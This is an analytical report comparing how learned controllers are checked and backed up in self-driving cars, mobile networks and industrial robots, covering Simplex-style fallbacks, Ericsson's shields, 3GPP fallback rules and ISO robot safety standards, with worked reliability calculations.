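NVIDIA and Mercedes-Benz have put a similar idea into a car on sale to the public, the CLA. Its software has an end-to-end model, a single learned system that turns sensor data directly into a path. A classical driving system, with separate perception and planning, runs alongside it. NVIDIA says the model does the core driving while the classical system adds redundancy and guardrails. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the design should make driving systems predictable and verifiable as well as intelligent.

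NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in a trade show speech in January 2026, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026*, that nobody could know the end-to-end model was perfectly safe without driving it forever. Kalra and Paddock quantified this difficulty. A "policy and safety evaluator" therefore lets the model drive if it is confident that the model can handle the situation, and otherwise returns control to the classical system.

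Other accounts describe the choice differently. At a demonstration covered in RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), NVIDIA's Sarah Tariq said the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the model's. Turing Post, which interviewed Ali Kani during a test ride, describes the classical system as having a veto. For example, the model might find a gap and propose turning right at a red light, but the classical system would block the turn if the rules forbade it.

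The car may well do all of these things, but each can go wrong in a different way. A test of confidence fails when the model is confidently wrong. A choice between two paths depends on how the software weighs safety against comfort. A veto stops only what somebody has thought to prohibit. None of these accounts gives the threshold for switching, how long a switch takes, how often it happens, how the evaluator measures confidence or whether the evaluator is learned. An outsider therefore can't repeat the lorry calculation for this car.

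The classical system is also complex, and Huang said it took NVIDIA six or seven years to build. He called it fully traceable, meaning that engineers can follow how it reaches a decision, but it is a complete driving system and much harder to verify than a controller that only brakes. NVIDIA's product page calls it "safety-certified", and Huang made the broader claim that every line of code in the car was safety certified. The company's safety report lists certificates and assessments for its operating system, chip and development processes, and an independent assessment of the driving software against UN requirements for complex electronics. These are useful evidence that NVIDIA controls ordinary faults, but the public can't judge from them how reliably the evaluator switches.

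The same is true of the CLA's top rating from Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme. Kani singles out the parts of the rating that cover emergency braking, lane-keeping and speed assistance, but these don't test how the car chooses between two driving systems in a city.

It is also unclear how many chips the system uses. Huang spoke of two Orin chips, while RoboHorizon reported that everything runs on one. With a single chip, one hardware fault could disable both the model and its fallback. Mehmood and colleagues suggest running untrusted controllers on separate hardware so that they can't crash an operating system that the monitor also needs.

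For now, the last fallback is the driver, because the CLA's system is Level 2. heise online's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* describes a 45-minute ride in a pre-production car. Three situations went less than perfectly, but none became dangerous. Mercedes' head of active safety told the reporter that the system had made the right decision 90% of the time in a test in Stuttgart. A driver would have had to intervene in the other 10% of situations. That was almost a year before the planned launch, so the finished product may be much better.

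The reporter also noticed that a second test car, with identical software and sensors, had a different strategy for changing lanes. In Mobility Engineering's *Riding Along With Mercedes and Its in-city Driver Assistance System*, a Mercedes representative said the car needn't manage every situation as long as the customer understands it and can work with it. It is reasonable for Mercedes to want the car to be predictable to the driver, but drivers will find it hard to learn what the car can't do if two copies of it behave differently in the same streets.

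Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes Mercedes' chief executive, Ola Källenius, as saying that a carmaker needn't be first but must make sure its product is robust. But if Tariq is right that the car usually takes the model's path, Mercedes uses the learned controller for most of the driving without waiting until someone can predict its behavior. It relies on the classical system and the driver to limit the damage if the model makes a mistake.

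Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that NVIDIA plans to use both driving systems in a new S-Class designed to support future robotaxis. Turing Post reports that the Level 4 hardware has two computers, so that one can keep running if the other fails. With no driver to take over after a failure, the software would have to bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

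### Waymo's learned checker

Waymo's taxis already have nobody in the driving seat. *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (Waymo, August 2026) gives a fuller description of the separate layer that checks every path the driving system proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. If a path breaks a limit or risks a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop".

Unlike the classical system in the CLA, this layer is AI-based. Waymo writes that it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, and reasoning inspired by generative AI. In the original Simplex design, engineers can leave the driving controller unproved because they have verified the monitor. If the monitor is also learned, they again need a way to know when it will fail.

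A learned checker may still be worth using. Judging a path is often easier than finding one, so the checker may be more reliable than the learned driver it checks. It may also handle exceptions that are hard to write down. If a police officer waves cars through a red light, a checker that applies only the rule about red lights will block the correct action. Waymo uses a model that combines vision and language to help the Driver interpret such signals, but it doesn't say whether the validation layer can make the same exception.

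The checking layer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the Driver. Waymo calls the layer independent, but it also wrote in December 2025 that the foundation model behind the Driver produces both possible paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies heavily on those signals, it could miss the Driver's errors for the same reason the Critic could. The layer's checks against physical limits would still catch some of these errors, such as a turn too sharp for the car's speed.

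Waymo doesn't say how much the layer depends on the shared model, how often it rejects a path or how many dangerous paths it misses. It also doesn't say whether the car tries another path, brakes in its lane or pulls over after a rejection. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, treats the December account as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets. The two posts describe the kind of protection the cars have, but in too little detail for anyone outside the company to estimate how well it works.

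### The case for a single model

Some developers think that these extra layers limit what a car can do. According to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are building end-to-end systems that they say are capable of humanlike reasoning. There is a serious technical argument for their approach, and even the firms that use separate checks accept parts of it.

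A conventional driving system passes information through a series of modules that detect objects, predict where they will go, and plan a path. Each module passes on only a summary, so the planner may never receive the detail it needed to make sense of an unusual situation. A single model can learn which details matter. NVIDIA argues in its safety report that a unified model avoids overcomplicated pipelines and handles real-world situations more holistically.

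Hand-written driving rules also take a lot of work. Vitelli and colleagues explain that engineers must add or retune part of the planner for each new kind of situation, and that the results transfer poorly to new places. Waymo also found that its early collection of specialised modules became impossible to maintain at scale, and it now prefers a few large models that learn from data what is relevant.

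These arguments are stronger against writing a whole driver by hand than against checking a learned one. Vitelli and colleagues argue that it takes far less engineering to specify that a car must not hit things than to specify how it should balance comfort, safety and progress on every street. An end-to-end model can also have a separate check, as the CLA's does.

The better objection to checks is that they give false alarms, which matter more as the learned model improves. In an invented example, a model proposes one dangerous path in a million, and a checker catches 95% of these but also rejects one safe path in 10,000. The checker then intervenes unnecessarily about 105 times for each dangerous path it catches. If one in 50 of those interventions caused a crash as bad as the ones the checker prevents, perhaps because the car braked hard in front of a lorry, the checker would cause about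 two crashes for each one it prevented. If only one in 1,000 did, it would prevent more than nine crashes for each one it caused.

With a worse model, which proposed one dangerous path in every 1,000, the same checker would stop more than nine dangerous paths for every false alarm. SafetyNet's network was much closer to this worse model, and its fallback was clearly worth having. Its results are therefore weak evidence of whether a fallback would improve an excellent driving model in 2026. A false alarm in a rare situation could also be particularly harmful, for instance if a rule against leaving the road surface stopped a car from mounting the kerb to escape a runaway truck.

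Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that the company had tried purely end-to-end systems and that they could not meet its safety standard at the scale at which it operates. He said that even the best models still hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake. Waymo has more driverless experience than most companies, but he gave no figures, and Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants for the industry favour its own head start.

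According to heise online, NVIDIA's robotics director, Jim Fan, said after a drive with version 14 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving that he could at times hardly tell whether a person or a neural network was driving. His impression is good evidence that the system drives well in ordinary traffic, but the dispute is about failures too rare to show up on one drive.

A useful test would run the same modern model with and without the check, on the same sensors and roads, and count both the crashes the check prevents and those its needless interventions cause. Vitelli and colleagues did the first half of this test in simulation in 2021. Waymo and NVIDIA could run the test with their current systems, but their published descriptions include no such results.

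## Comparison with the existing controller in mobile networks

Mobile operators can test a learned controller against the existing one much more easily than carmakers can. A network has thousands of cells, and each reports its performance at least hourly. An operator can therefore run the learned controller in some cells and the existing one in others, then compare the results. If the learned controller does at least as well, it meets the definition of safety that Aumayr and colleagues used at Ericsson in 2020.

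The operator has to allow some margin, because no trial can show that two controllers perform exactly alike. Suppose it measures the change in throughput (the rate at which users receive data) in $n$ cells. The changes average $\bar d$, with a standard deviation of $s$, and the operator will tolerate an average loss of at most $m$. It can accept the new controller with about 95% confidence if

$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} > -m.$$

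If $s$ is 20% and $m$ is 1%, a trial in 100 cells needs an average measured gain of about 2.3% to pass. A trial in 10,000 cells would pass even with a measured loss of 0.6%. The cars in Kalra and Paddock's analysis needed 275 million miles because deaths are rare, whereas every cell produces a useful measurement every hour. The formula treats the cells as independent, but tilting one antenna also affects the cells around it. A few cells can also get much worse even when the average is good.

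### Copying the old controller where data are thin

Before a live trial, engineers can train a new controller on records of what the old one did. This is risky for actions the old controller seldom took. If it tilted an antenna up only three times in some situation, and traffic happened to fall each time, tilting up will look very effective. Training favours the action with the highest estimated reward, so it tends to select actions that looked good by chance.

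Vannella and colleagues dealt with this in their 2020 tilt study by using a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping. The method counts how many records $N(s,a)$ there are of each action $a$ in each state $s$, and puts the rare combinations in a set:

$$\mathfrak{B} = \{(s,a) : N(s,a) < N_\wedge\}.$$

The new policy keeps the old policy's probability for every combination in this set and assigns the remaining probability to the well-recorded action with the highest estimated reward.

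In an invented example, the old policy leaves the tilt alone 80% of the time in some state, tilts up 15% and tilts down 5%. With 1,000 records of that state and a threshold of 100, only tilting down is too rare, with 50 records. The new policy keeps tilting down 5% of the time and gives the other 95% to either "up" or "no change". With 500 records, tilting up is also too rare, with 75 records, so the new policy is identical to the old one. A very high threshold always returns the old policy, and a threshold of zero gives ordinary reinforcement learning.

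The method can only improve on a controller that has varied its actions. If the controller always takes the same action in a given state, the records contain no alternatives, and the method would copy it everywhere. Real records are often close to this. For example, the rule-based controller that made the 309,000 recorded decisions on 4G networks mostly left the tilt unchanged. Bouton, Mitsioni and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Network Control with a World Model*, note that trying varied actions on a live network may be unsafe, which leaves gaps in the data. More cautious operators therefore have less evidence for changing anything.

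Vannella and colleagues tested the method in a simulated network of 7 base stations, 21 cells and 2,000 users. They started from two baselines: a hand-written rule from a real network and a learned policy whose training they had stopped early. The reward is a negative number that combines penalties for problems with coverage, capacity and signal quality, so zero would be perfect. The table gives results for 100 records and a threshold of 100, over 20 runs.

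| Controller | Average reward | Average in the worst 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Half-trained policy | −0.327 | −0.448 |
| New policy based on it | −0.278 | −0.399 |
| Hand-written rule | −0.219 | −0.309 |
| New policy based on it | −0.151 | −0.224 |
| Best policy found | −0.141 | −0.211 |

The new policy closed 87% of the gap between the hand-written rule and the best policy, and also did better in the worst runs. But the policy based on the half-trained baseline beat that baseline and still did worse than the hand-written rule, so beating a baseline means little when the baseline is poor.

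The copying rule also doesn't easily explain these results. With only 100 records, practically no action can reach a threshold of 100, so strict copying should have returned the old policy unchanged. The policy probably changed because Vannella and colleagues apply the rule when they estimate future rewards during training, while the finished controller chooses its actions at random, with probabilities based on the learned scores, and nothing in that step forces it to copy the old policy. The simulation is good evidence that this controller did better than the existing one, but the argument that it is safe because it copies the old policy doesn't really apply to it.

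When Vannella and colleagues varied the threshold, the policy based on the hand-written rule became very unstable, especially in the worst cell. They suggest this is because the rule rarely varies its actions. An operator would have to choose the threshold before deployment, and a poor choice could remove much of the benefit.

### A shield that consults the old controller

The method above produces a finished policy from old records. Aumayr and colleagues wanted to let a controller keep learning on the network, which means letting it try things. Their shield stands between the network and one or more learned agents, and works in the same way at every step:

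1. Each agent and each baseline proposes an action for the cell: tilt up, tilt down or no change.
2. The shield chooses one of the proposals and carries it out.
3. The shield tells the agents and baselines which action it took and what happened, so an agent can learn even from steps on which the shield overruled it.

They tried two ways of choosing an action, in a simulated network the same size as Vannella and colleagues'. In one, a neural network predicts how each proposed action would affect coverage, capacity and quality, and the shield chooses the action with the best predicted result. They trained this predictor on simulated data and found that one trained on records from a real network did about as well.

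The predictor is also learned, and Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge that it is less accurate on unfamiliar data. If it wrongly predicts that a bad action will work well, the shield will choose that action over the baseline's. It is also unclear how much the agent adds. The agents in this experiment learned to maximise only the immediate reward and had only three possible actions, so a good predictor could simply score all three.

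The other version hands over control gradually. At each decision, the shield uses the baseline's action with probability $k$ and the agent's with probability $1-k$. At first $k$ is close to 1. Every $w$ episodes, the shield compares the average reward in the last $w$ episodes with that in the $w$ before, and updates

$$k \leftarrow \begin{cases} \max(0,\, k-d) & \text{if the recent average is at least as high,} \\ k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

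Aumayr and colleagues chose $d = 0.1$ and $w = 2$. Going from 1 to 0 takes ten reductions, so the agent needs at least 20 episodes to gain full control. Their test episodes had 20 steps each, so the handover takes at least 400 decisions per cell. Bouton and colleagues describe an earlier tilt agent that proposed one change a day. At that pace, the handover would take more than a year.

The update has a weakness, because it compares the network's performance with its own recent past and never directly with the baseline's. If the agent is slightly worse than the baseline and never improves, the reward falls when $k$ falls, and the next comparison will probably prevent another reduction. But the comparison after that is between two periods with the same $k$, so the result is down to chance, and eventually $k$ falls again. By my arithmetic, such an agent would take over completely in roughly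 40 to 55 episodes on average. The rule never raises $k$ again, even if performance later gets worse.

Aumayr and colleagues trained each agent six times with different random seeds and looked mainly at early training. Without a shield, the agent began well below the baseline, particularly on coverage. With the predictor, it stayed close to the baseline from the start and soon did slightly better. With the gradual handover, it followed the baseline while learning and then overtook it. The shielded agents learned slightly more slowly but eventually beat the baselines in most cases.

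Six runs are too few to rule out occasional failures. If one training run in ten failed, there would be a 53% chance of seeing no failures in six runs. Tilt also had no effect on capacity in any of these simulations, so the experiment left out half of the usual trade-off.

The main limit, which Aumayr and colleagues acknowledge, is that a safe baseline must exist. Without one, the shield cannot test whether a proposed action is safe enough. A baseline may also be safe in only part of a network, and the operator then has to know which part. Ericsson's later shield based on temporal logic needs no baseline, but someone has to write down the requirement instead.

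### When old and new differ on several measures

A new controller may do better than the old one on one measure and worse on another. Bouton and colleagues, also at Ericsson, found this when they tried to save energy by putting cells to sleep. Several frequencies often cover the same area, and a network can switch some of them off when traffic is light. Their users then move to the remaining frequencies, which may become congested.

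The existing controller in their study operates only between 1 a.m. and 7 a.m. It puts a cell to sleep when its utilisation falls below 10%, and wakes it when the utilisation of the cell covering for it rises above 25%. Every hour, the new controller uses a learned model of the network to forecast the effects of many sequences of switching cells on or off over the next few hours. From the sequences forecast to keep throughput above a set level, it picks the one with the most cell sleep and carries out the first action.

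In ten simulated scenarios of four days each, the new controller balanced cell sleep and service better than the old rule or a controller trained by reinforcement learning did. Bouton and colleagues then used a week of records from a live network with 150 sectors to work out what the new controller would have done. They could not apply its actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which all the traffic from a sleeping cell moves to one other cell in the same sector.

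| Controller | Sleep per day | Share of cases with utilisation of 60% or more |
|---|---|---|
| Existing rule | 4.5 hours | 0.4% |
| New, minimum 50 Mbit/s | 18.4 hours | 1.9% |
| New, minimum 60 Mbit/s | 13.4 hours | 1.1% |
| New, minimum 50 Mbit/s, with full uncertainty | 16.0 hours | 2.2% |
| New, minimum 60 Mbit/s, with full uncertainty | 11.0 hours | 1.5% |

The new controller would have let cells sleep two to four times as long, but the estimated overloads were about three to five times as common. Whether it is "at least as good" as the existing controller depends on how the operator values energy against congestion. Part of the extra sleep comes from the longer hours in which the new controller can let cells sleep, since the old rule can never give more than six hours.

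The last two rows show that gains in simulation can fail to carry over to real data. They come from a version that allows for random variation in the network as well as gaps in the model's knowledge. In simulation, this version was more cautious and avoided more service failures. On the real data, it was still more cautious about sleep but had more overloads. Bouton and colleagues suggest that its predictions may have been inaccurate, or that the controller should account for congestion directly.

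They also found that a model can predict well and still be useless for control. One simpler model had learned to predict that cells would carry their usual traffic. When the controller switched a cell off, the model still predicted nearly normal use, although a sleeping cell carries no traffic. An engineer who checked only the model's average error on past data could easily miss this.

Bouton and colleagues conclude that the model and the controller's limits may need more work before use in the field. They would also keep the base station's old rule-based software, which can wake a cell within seconds if traffic rises. The learned controller acts only once an hour, but with this software in place, a bad decision would usually last much less than that.

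### What persuaded a customer

Ericsson's white paper *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (June 2026) argues that good performance figures are not enough for AI in telecom networks. Its best example is an energy-saving agent, trained by reinforcement learning, that moved from a simulator to a customer's network. Ericsson writes that explanations of the agent's behaviour led the customer to trust this move.

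Before deployment, the researchers measured how much each input contributed to the agent's decisions. They used Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every possible order of adding the inputs. Suppose an agent's score for activating an antenna is 0 with no information, 40 given only the load, 10 given only the throughput and 70 given both. Load adds 40 when it comes first and 60 when it comes second, so its contribution is 50. Throughput adds 10 or 30, so its contribution is 20.

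These figures can show that an agent relies on an input that should be irrelevant, which would be a good reason not to deploy it. Sensible figures are much weaker evidence for deploying it, because an agent can use the right inputs and still make bad decisions in unfamiliar conditions.

After deployment, a second method summarised the agent's past actions in sentences. A user can query when the agent activates an antenna, and the software lists low throughput on a certain frequency layer (86%) or a combination of three conditions (67%). Ericsson doesn't define these percentages. If they are the share of such cases in which the agent activated an antenna, it didn't do so in about one in seven cases for the first condition and one in three for the second. An engineer trying to foresee failures would mostly want to know about these exceptions.

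The white paper also recommends two tests that come closer to checking predictability, because engineers state the expected result beforehand. In an invariance test, they make a change to the input that should not affect the output, and check that it doesn't. In a directional expectation test, they make a change that should move the output in a known direction, and check that it does. For the energy-saving agent, they might check that heavier traffic never makes it more likely to switch an antenna off.

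Little information about the deployment is public. The white paper's source is an announcement by the Norwegian operator Telenor that Telecoms Tech News covered in March 2025. The announcement describes a proof of concept trained on real data in a simulated environment. The simulated results indicated that it could cut the energy use of radio units by up to 4% beyond what Telenor's existing power-saving features save. Explainable AI appears only in a list of subjects the two companies work on together.

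An undated page from Telenor's laboratory, *How can AI agents ensure a self-driving and more sustainable future*, reports a preliminary saving of 3%, with 17% fewer cases in which throughput fell below 20 Mbit/s. At the time of writing, the team still had to verify the work in the real world. The agent may well have gone live between the announcement and the white paper, but neither company gives a live result in these documents. The claim that explanations won the customer's trust therefore depends on the supplier's account. Telenor also had a simulated saving to consider, and nobody has published how much weight it gave to the saving and how much to the explanations.

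Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum* reports that a different Ericsson product, Predictive Cell Energy Management, has run on the Danish operator's live network since May 2024. It reduced the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by roughly 5% in the part of the network where it operates, and saved an estimated 800 MWh. This is much better evidence that automated energy saving works in practice, but it doesn't show that Telenor's agent saves energy. The slides *An evaluation of RAN sustainability strategies in production networks* describe reinforcement learning for saving energy as tested only in simulation, and note a general lack of evidence on what energy-saving policies achieve in real networks.

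### Monitoring and going back

An operator that can quickly detect a bad controller and return to the old one has less need to foresee the failure. 3GPP, which writes the technical standards for mobile networks, applies this idea in Technical Report 38.843. The report studies AI for the radio link between phones and base stations, for uses such as predicting which beam will reach a phone best. It treats monitoring, deactivation, switching between models and fallback to non-AI operation as normal parts of managing a model.

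The network can monitor a model by comparing its predictions with later measurements, tracking overall results such as throughput, or checking whether its inputs still resemble the training data. Only the last can give a warning before performance drops. Either the network or the phone may decide to fall back.

Updates are harder to deal with because manufacturers traditionally test a type of phone against the standard before they sell it, but a learned model may change afterwards. Companies in 3GPP have debated whether to test each updated model before activation or to monitor updated models after deployment and deactivate those that do badly. Testing first gives some evidence, but it slows down updates and covers only the test conditions. Monitoring covers the conditions that phones actually meet, but when a model fails, some users will be affected before the network reacts.

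For ordinary traffic, this trade-off can be worthwhile. If an update cuts throughput by 30% for ten minutes before the network deactivates it, half an hour with a model that is 10% faster makes up the loss. The calculation is different if the failure prevents an emergency call. Fallback also requires operators and manufacturers to keep the non-AI method working, so 3GPP's approach, like the Ericsson shield, works only where there is an acceptable baseline.

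### AI radio products sold on throughput

On 11 June 2026, Ericsson launched a software subscription called AI in RAN, the same month it published its white paper on trust. Ericsson's *The RAN gets smarter* (2026) advertises up to 20% higher download throughput and up to 10% better spectral efficiency, which is the amount of data a network can send in a given amount of spectrum. The operators quoted in the announcement mostly talk about performance, efficiency and energy, and none mentions being able to predict the software's failures.

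The main feature is a neural network for link adaptation, in which a base station chooses how densely to pack the data in each transmission and how much error correction to add. If it packs the data too densely or adds too little error correction, the phone can't decode the data and the base station has to send it again, while packing it too sparsely or adding too much wastes capacity. Base stations have mostly made this choice with hand-written rules, so those rules are an obvious baseline for the neural network.

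Ericsson has compared the two on live networks:

- In May 2026, Ericsson (2026) announced large-scale commercial trials with T-Mobile in the United States and performance gains of up to 15%. RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson AI in RAN* gives the gain in spectral efficiency as roughly 10% over rule-based schedulers, and advises some caution because these are the vendor's figures from a friendly trial.
- In August, Ericsson (2026) reported results from SoftBank's network in Japan. Throughput rose by up to about 50% and spectral efficiency by up to about 25%, but the average gain across all the locations was about 10% on both measures.

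The average gain is the more useful figure for an operator deciding whether to buy, and it seems to be around 10% on both networks. It doesn't show that the new software did at least as well as the existing controller at every site, because the average would also be 10% if nine sites gained 12% and one lost 8%. The SoftBank announcement gives the best result and the average, but not the worst result. The companies also evaluated robustness and stability, but the announcement gives no figures for either.

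Other operators have followed. Orange Spain and Ericsson tested the same feature on a live network in Madrid in July 2026 (Telecompaper, *Ericsson and Orange Spain complete Europe's first live AI RAN trial*). In October, Nokia and O2 ran an AI radio feature at London Paddington while the site served customers (Daws, 2026, *O2 and Nokia deploy AI-RAN on live 5G network*). Tomás (2026) reported in September that around 15 Ericsson customers had live deployments or trials (*Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale*).

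AI radio software may already be in wide use. IEEE ComSoc's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss* reports an estimate by Ericsson's chief technology officer that about 60,000 network nodes run the company's software, with gains of 20–25% from the first models. It also cites a report of a gain of around 10% from link adaptation. Nokia claims more than 20% for its platform and aims for over 100% by 2028. These figures are hard to compare because the gain depends heavily on traffic, equipment and the quality of the old software.

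These sales are evidence against the idea that firms always put predictability before performance. But link adaptation is an unusually favourable case for learned controllers. A wrong choice usually wastes a few milliseconds, the base station detects the error almost at once, and the controller can only choose among data rates that the standard already allows. An operator can tolerate many unforeseen errors of this kind if average performance improves.

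Operators are more careful with changes that could do greater damage. RCR Wireless News notes that Ericsson says little about oversight, rollback or explainability for the part of its product that lets AI agents act on a live network. Deutsche Telekom is extending such agents from its radio network to the rest of its operations, but *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* (Tomás, 2026) reports that the company will still require a person to approve critical changes.

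## Certified safety functions around learned robot controllers

A factory needs protection that acts before a robot arm breaks someone's wrist, whereas a mobile operator can switch off a bad controller after it has slowed some downloads. Factories had such protection long before robots used learned controllers. Separate safety functions limit a robot's speed, force or reach, or stop it, whatever its main controller commands. A factory can therefore replace a hand-written program with a learned policy and keep the same safety functions.

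When a robot arm has a shield that has been proved safe, the safety argument also doesn't depend on the learned policy. But the proof assumes that the sensors and electronics work, and certification deals largely with how often those parts fail.

### How the standards rate a stop

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. For example, a light curtain is a row of beams across the entrance to a robot's cell. When a worker walks through it, the curtain detects the interruption, a safety computer determines that the robot must stop, and two switches cut the power to its motors. The second switch is a backup in case the first one sticks.

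ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related controls of machines, gives the whole chain a performance level from a (the lowest) to e. The level depends mainly on the probability per hour of a dangerous failure, meaning one that would stop the safety function from working when needed. Engineers estimate this probability from how long the components last, how much of the chain is duplicated, and what share of faults the system detects automatically. They also check that a single cause, such as overheating, is unlikely to disable both copies of a part.

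Level d allows up to one dangerous failure per million hours, or one in 114 years of continuous operation. Level c allows three per million hours, and level e allows one per ten million. The probability for the whole chain is the sum of the probabilities for its three parts. In a Siemens example cited by Ding and colleagues, detection contributes $9.06 \times 10^{-10}$ per hour and evaluation $5.00 \times 10^{-9}$, together about 6% of the level e limit.

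These rates measure dangerous failures, not accidents. At level d, a thousand robots that each run for 6,000 hours a year could have up to six dangerous failures a year. A failure injures someone only if that person comes too close before anyone notices and repairs the fault.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, uses these levels. The 2011 edition set level d for safety-related controls in general, as IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains. The 2025 edition gives each safety function its own default level, which designers can depart from if they do a more thorough risk assessment.

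| Safety function | What it must do | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | c |
| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that the protective devices are meant to control | d |
| Reduced speed | Keep the robot below a set speed of at most 250 mm/s | d |

The emergency stop probably has the lower default because it is only a supplement. Someone has to reach the button, whereas a light curtain triggers a protective stop automatically.

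The new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition, according to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*. The new edition also adds a class for robots too weak to do much harm, which usually need only level b. Jacek Taczała of Mitsubishi Electric gives the class's limits as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 mm/s. Since 7 September 2026, a robot built to the new edition has been presumed under EU law to meet the safety requirements that the edition covers.

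### The distance at which a robot must begin to stop

ISO 10218 lets a robot work near people without a fence if it always stops before they can touch it. This is called speed and separation monitoring. The robot must begin to stop when the distance to the nearest person falls to

$$S = v_h\,(t_r + t_s) + v_r\,t_r + d_s + m.$$

Here $v_h$ is the person's speed towards the robot and $v_r$ is the robot's speed towards the person. The system reacts in time $t_r$, and the robot then stops in time $t_s$ over distance $d_s$. The margin $m$ covers errors in the measured positions and how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

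Take a person walking at 1.6 m/s and a robot moving at 1 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds over 0.15 metres, and the margins total 0.2 metres. Then

$$S = 1.6 \times 0.4 + 1 \times 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 \text{ metres}.$$

More than half of the 1.09 metres is the distance the person walks while the robot reacts and stops. If the robot moved at half the speed with the same braking, it would stop in 0.15 seconds over about 0.04 metres, and the required distance would shrink to 0.69 metres. If a person ran at 3 m/s towards the robot at its original speed, the required distance would be 1.65 metres, so 1.09 metres is enough only for people who move no faster than the engineers assumed.

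The formula has no term for the policy, so the arm stops in time even if the policy swings it towards a worker for no reason. This holds only if another safety function keeps the arm below 1 m/s and 0.3 seconds is long enough to stop it with any load and in any posture the policy might use. An outstretched arm carrying a heavy part takes longer to stop than a folded, empty one, so engineers have to use the worst-case stopping time.

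The standard also allows some robots to touch people within set limits on force and pressure and, like SARA shield, distinguishes clamping from pushing.

### What the certifier examines

A certifier checks the components in the safety chain, how they are connected, and whether the policy can interfere with them. As long as the safety function works without the policy, the certifier does not need to know how the policy chooses its actions or how often it succeeds.

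Even useful protection may not count toward a safety argument. Ding and colleagues gave their robot a laser scanner that makes it stop for obstacles, but they left the scanner out of theirs because they had not established its failure rate or its independence from the rest of the robot.

The certifier still needs to know something about the task. Part 1 of ISO 10218 describes the robot as an incomplete machine, because the danger also depends on the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings (ISO, 2025). If a policy picks up a knife instead of a box, contact becomes much more dangerous even if the robot stays within its speed and force limits. The certifier therefore needs to know what the robot may handle, but not how it will handle it.

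The separation no longer holds when the safety function itself contains a learned part. NVIDIA describes a safety concept in which cameras monitor a loading area and robots run at full speed until a worker enters it. The testing company TÜV Rheinland has inspected the concept, a step that comes before certifying a finished installation. If such a system detects people with a neural network, the network can miss someone even when no component has failed. Failure data for switches and circuits don't cover that kind of error, so the certifier faces the same problem as with Waymo's learned checker.

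### Dropped goods and failed tasks

A robot can obey every safety limit and still do its job badly. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that Amazon developed and uses to pack goods into fabric shelves. The robot had packed more than 500,000 items in a working warehouse. Amazon wanted it to handle 80% of the warehouse's items at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. It packed 224 an hour, while people packed 243.

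Amazon also counts dropped and damaged items as defects. The robot has to push its way into crowded bins behind elastic bands, where an item can catch on a band or get squeezed out by other items. A light curtain does not prevent these failures. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, note that Amazon's robot works in a zone without people. Based on interviews with roboticists, they estimate that such warehouse robots are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. A robot handling 224 items an hour for 20 hours a day would fail about 45 times a day at 99% reliability, and four or five times at 99.9%.

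Amazon deals with these failures partly by forecasting them. Learned models estimate how much space the robot could make in each bin and how likely each of a fixed set of movements is to succeed. The software then chooses which item to put where, and can reject a risky match. A person has already removed unsuitable items, such as liquids. Too much caution slows the work, though, because a shelf that leaves without a new item wastes at least 12 seconds, about three-quarters of the time the robot takes to pack one. Predictability improves performance here, so Amazon has a commercial reason to want it even where nobody could get hurt.

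### Robots that fall when the power is cut

All of these safety functions rely on a stopped robot being harmless. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stay upright by themselves. A walking robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so cutting the power makes it fall, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect.

Ding and colleagues, who work at Siemens, call this the "fail-passive gap". They built a 3-by-1.5-metre cell to find where the usual methods stop working. In it, a Unitree G1 humanoid carried small cubes between two stations. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone interrupted it, a safety computer sent a stop command by radio, and the robot was supposed to stand still and keep its balance. A timer triggered the same response if the radio link failed.

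Established methods can rate this chain until the stop command leaves the safety computer. They can't rate the robot's response, because its onboard computer isn't safety-rated hardware and nobody has established how often the balancing controller fails. The command might also arrive while the robot has one foot in the air. A robot arm stops when it loses power, whatever its policy is doing, but a walking robot needs its policy to carry out the stop. If that policy is learned, engineers still have to predict its behavior.

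A hypothetical example shows how reliable the policy would have to be. Suppose the robot runs around the clock, someone interrupts the curtain once a day, and the robot falls on one stop in 1,000. It would fall about once every 24,000 hours, roughly 40 times as often as level d allows a dangerous failure. Not every fall would hit someone, but each would happen just after a person had come close. To show with 95% confidence that falls are rare enough for level d, engineers would need about 125,000 consecutive stops without a fall. One robot stopping once a minute would take 87 days. This is far more practical than driving 275 million miles, but the result would apply only to the floors, loads and movements tested.

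The other option is to keep people further away, but that takes a lot of space. If a robot 1.7 metres tall lost power and took a second to topple, the distance in the earlier example would grow from 1.09 to about 3.8 metres, longer than the Siemens cell.

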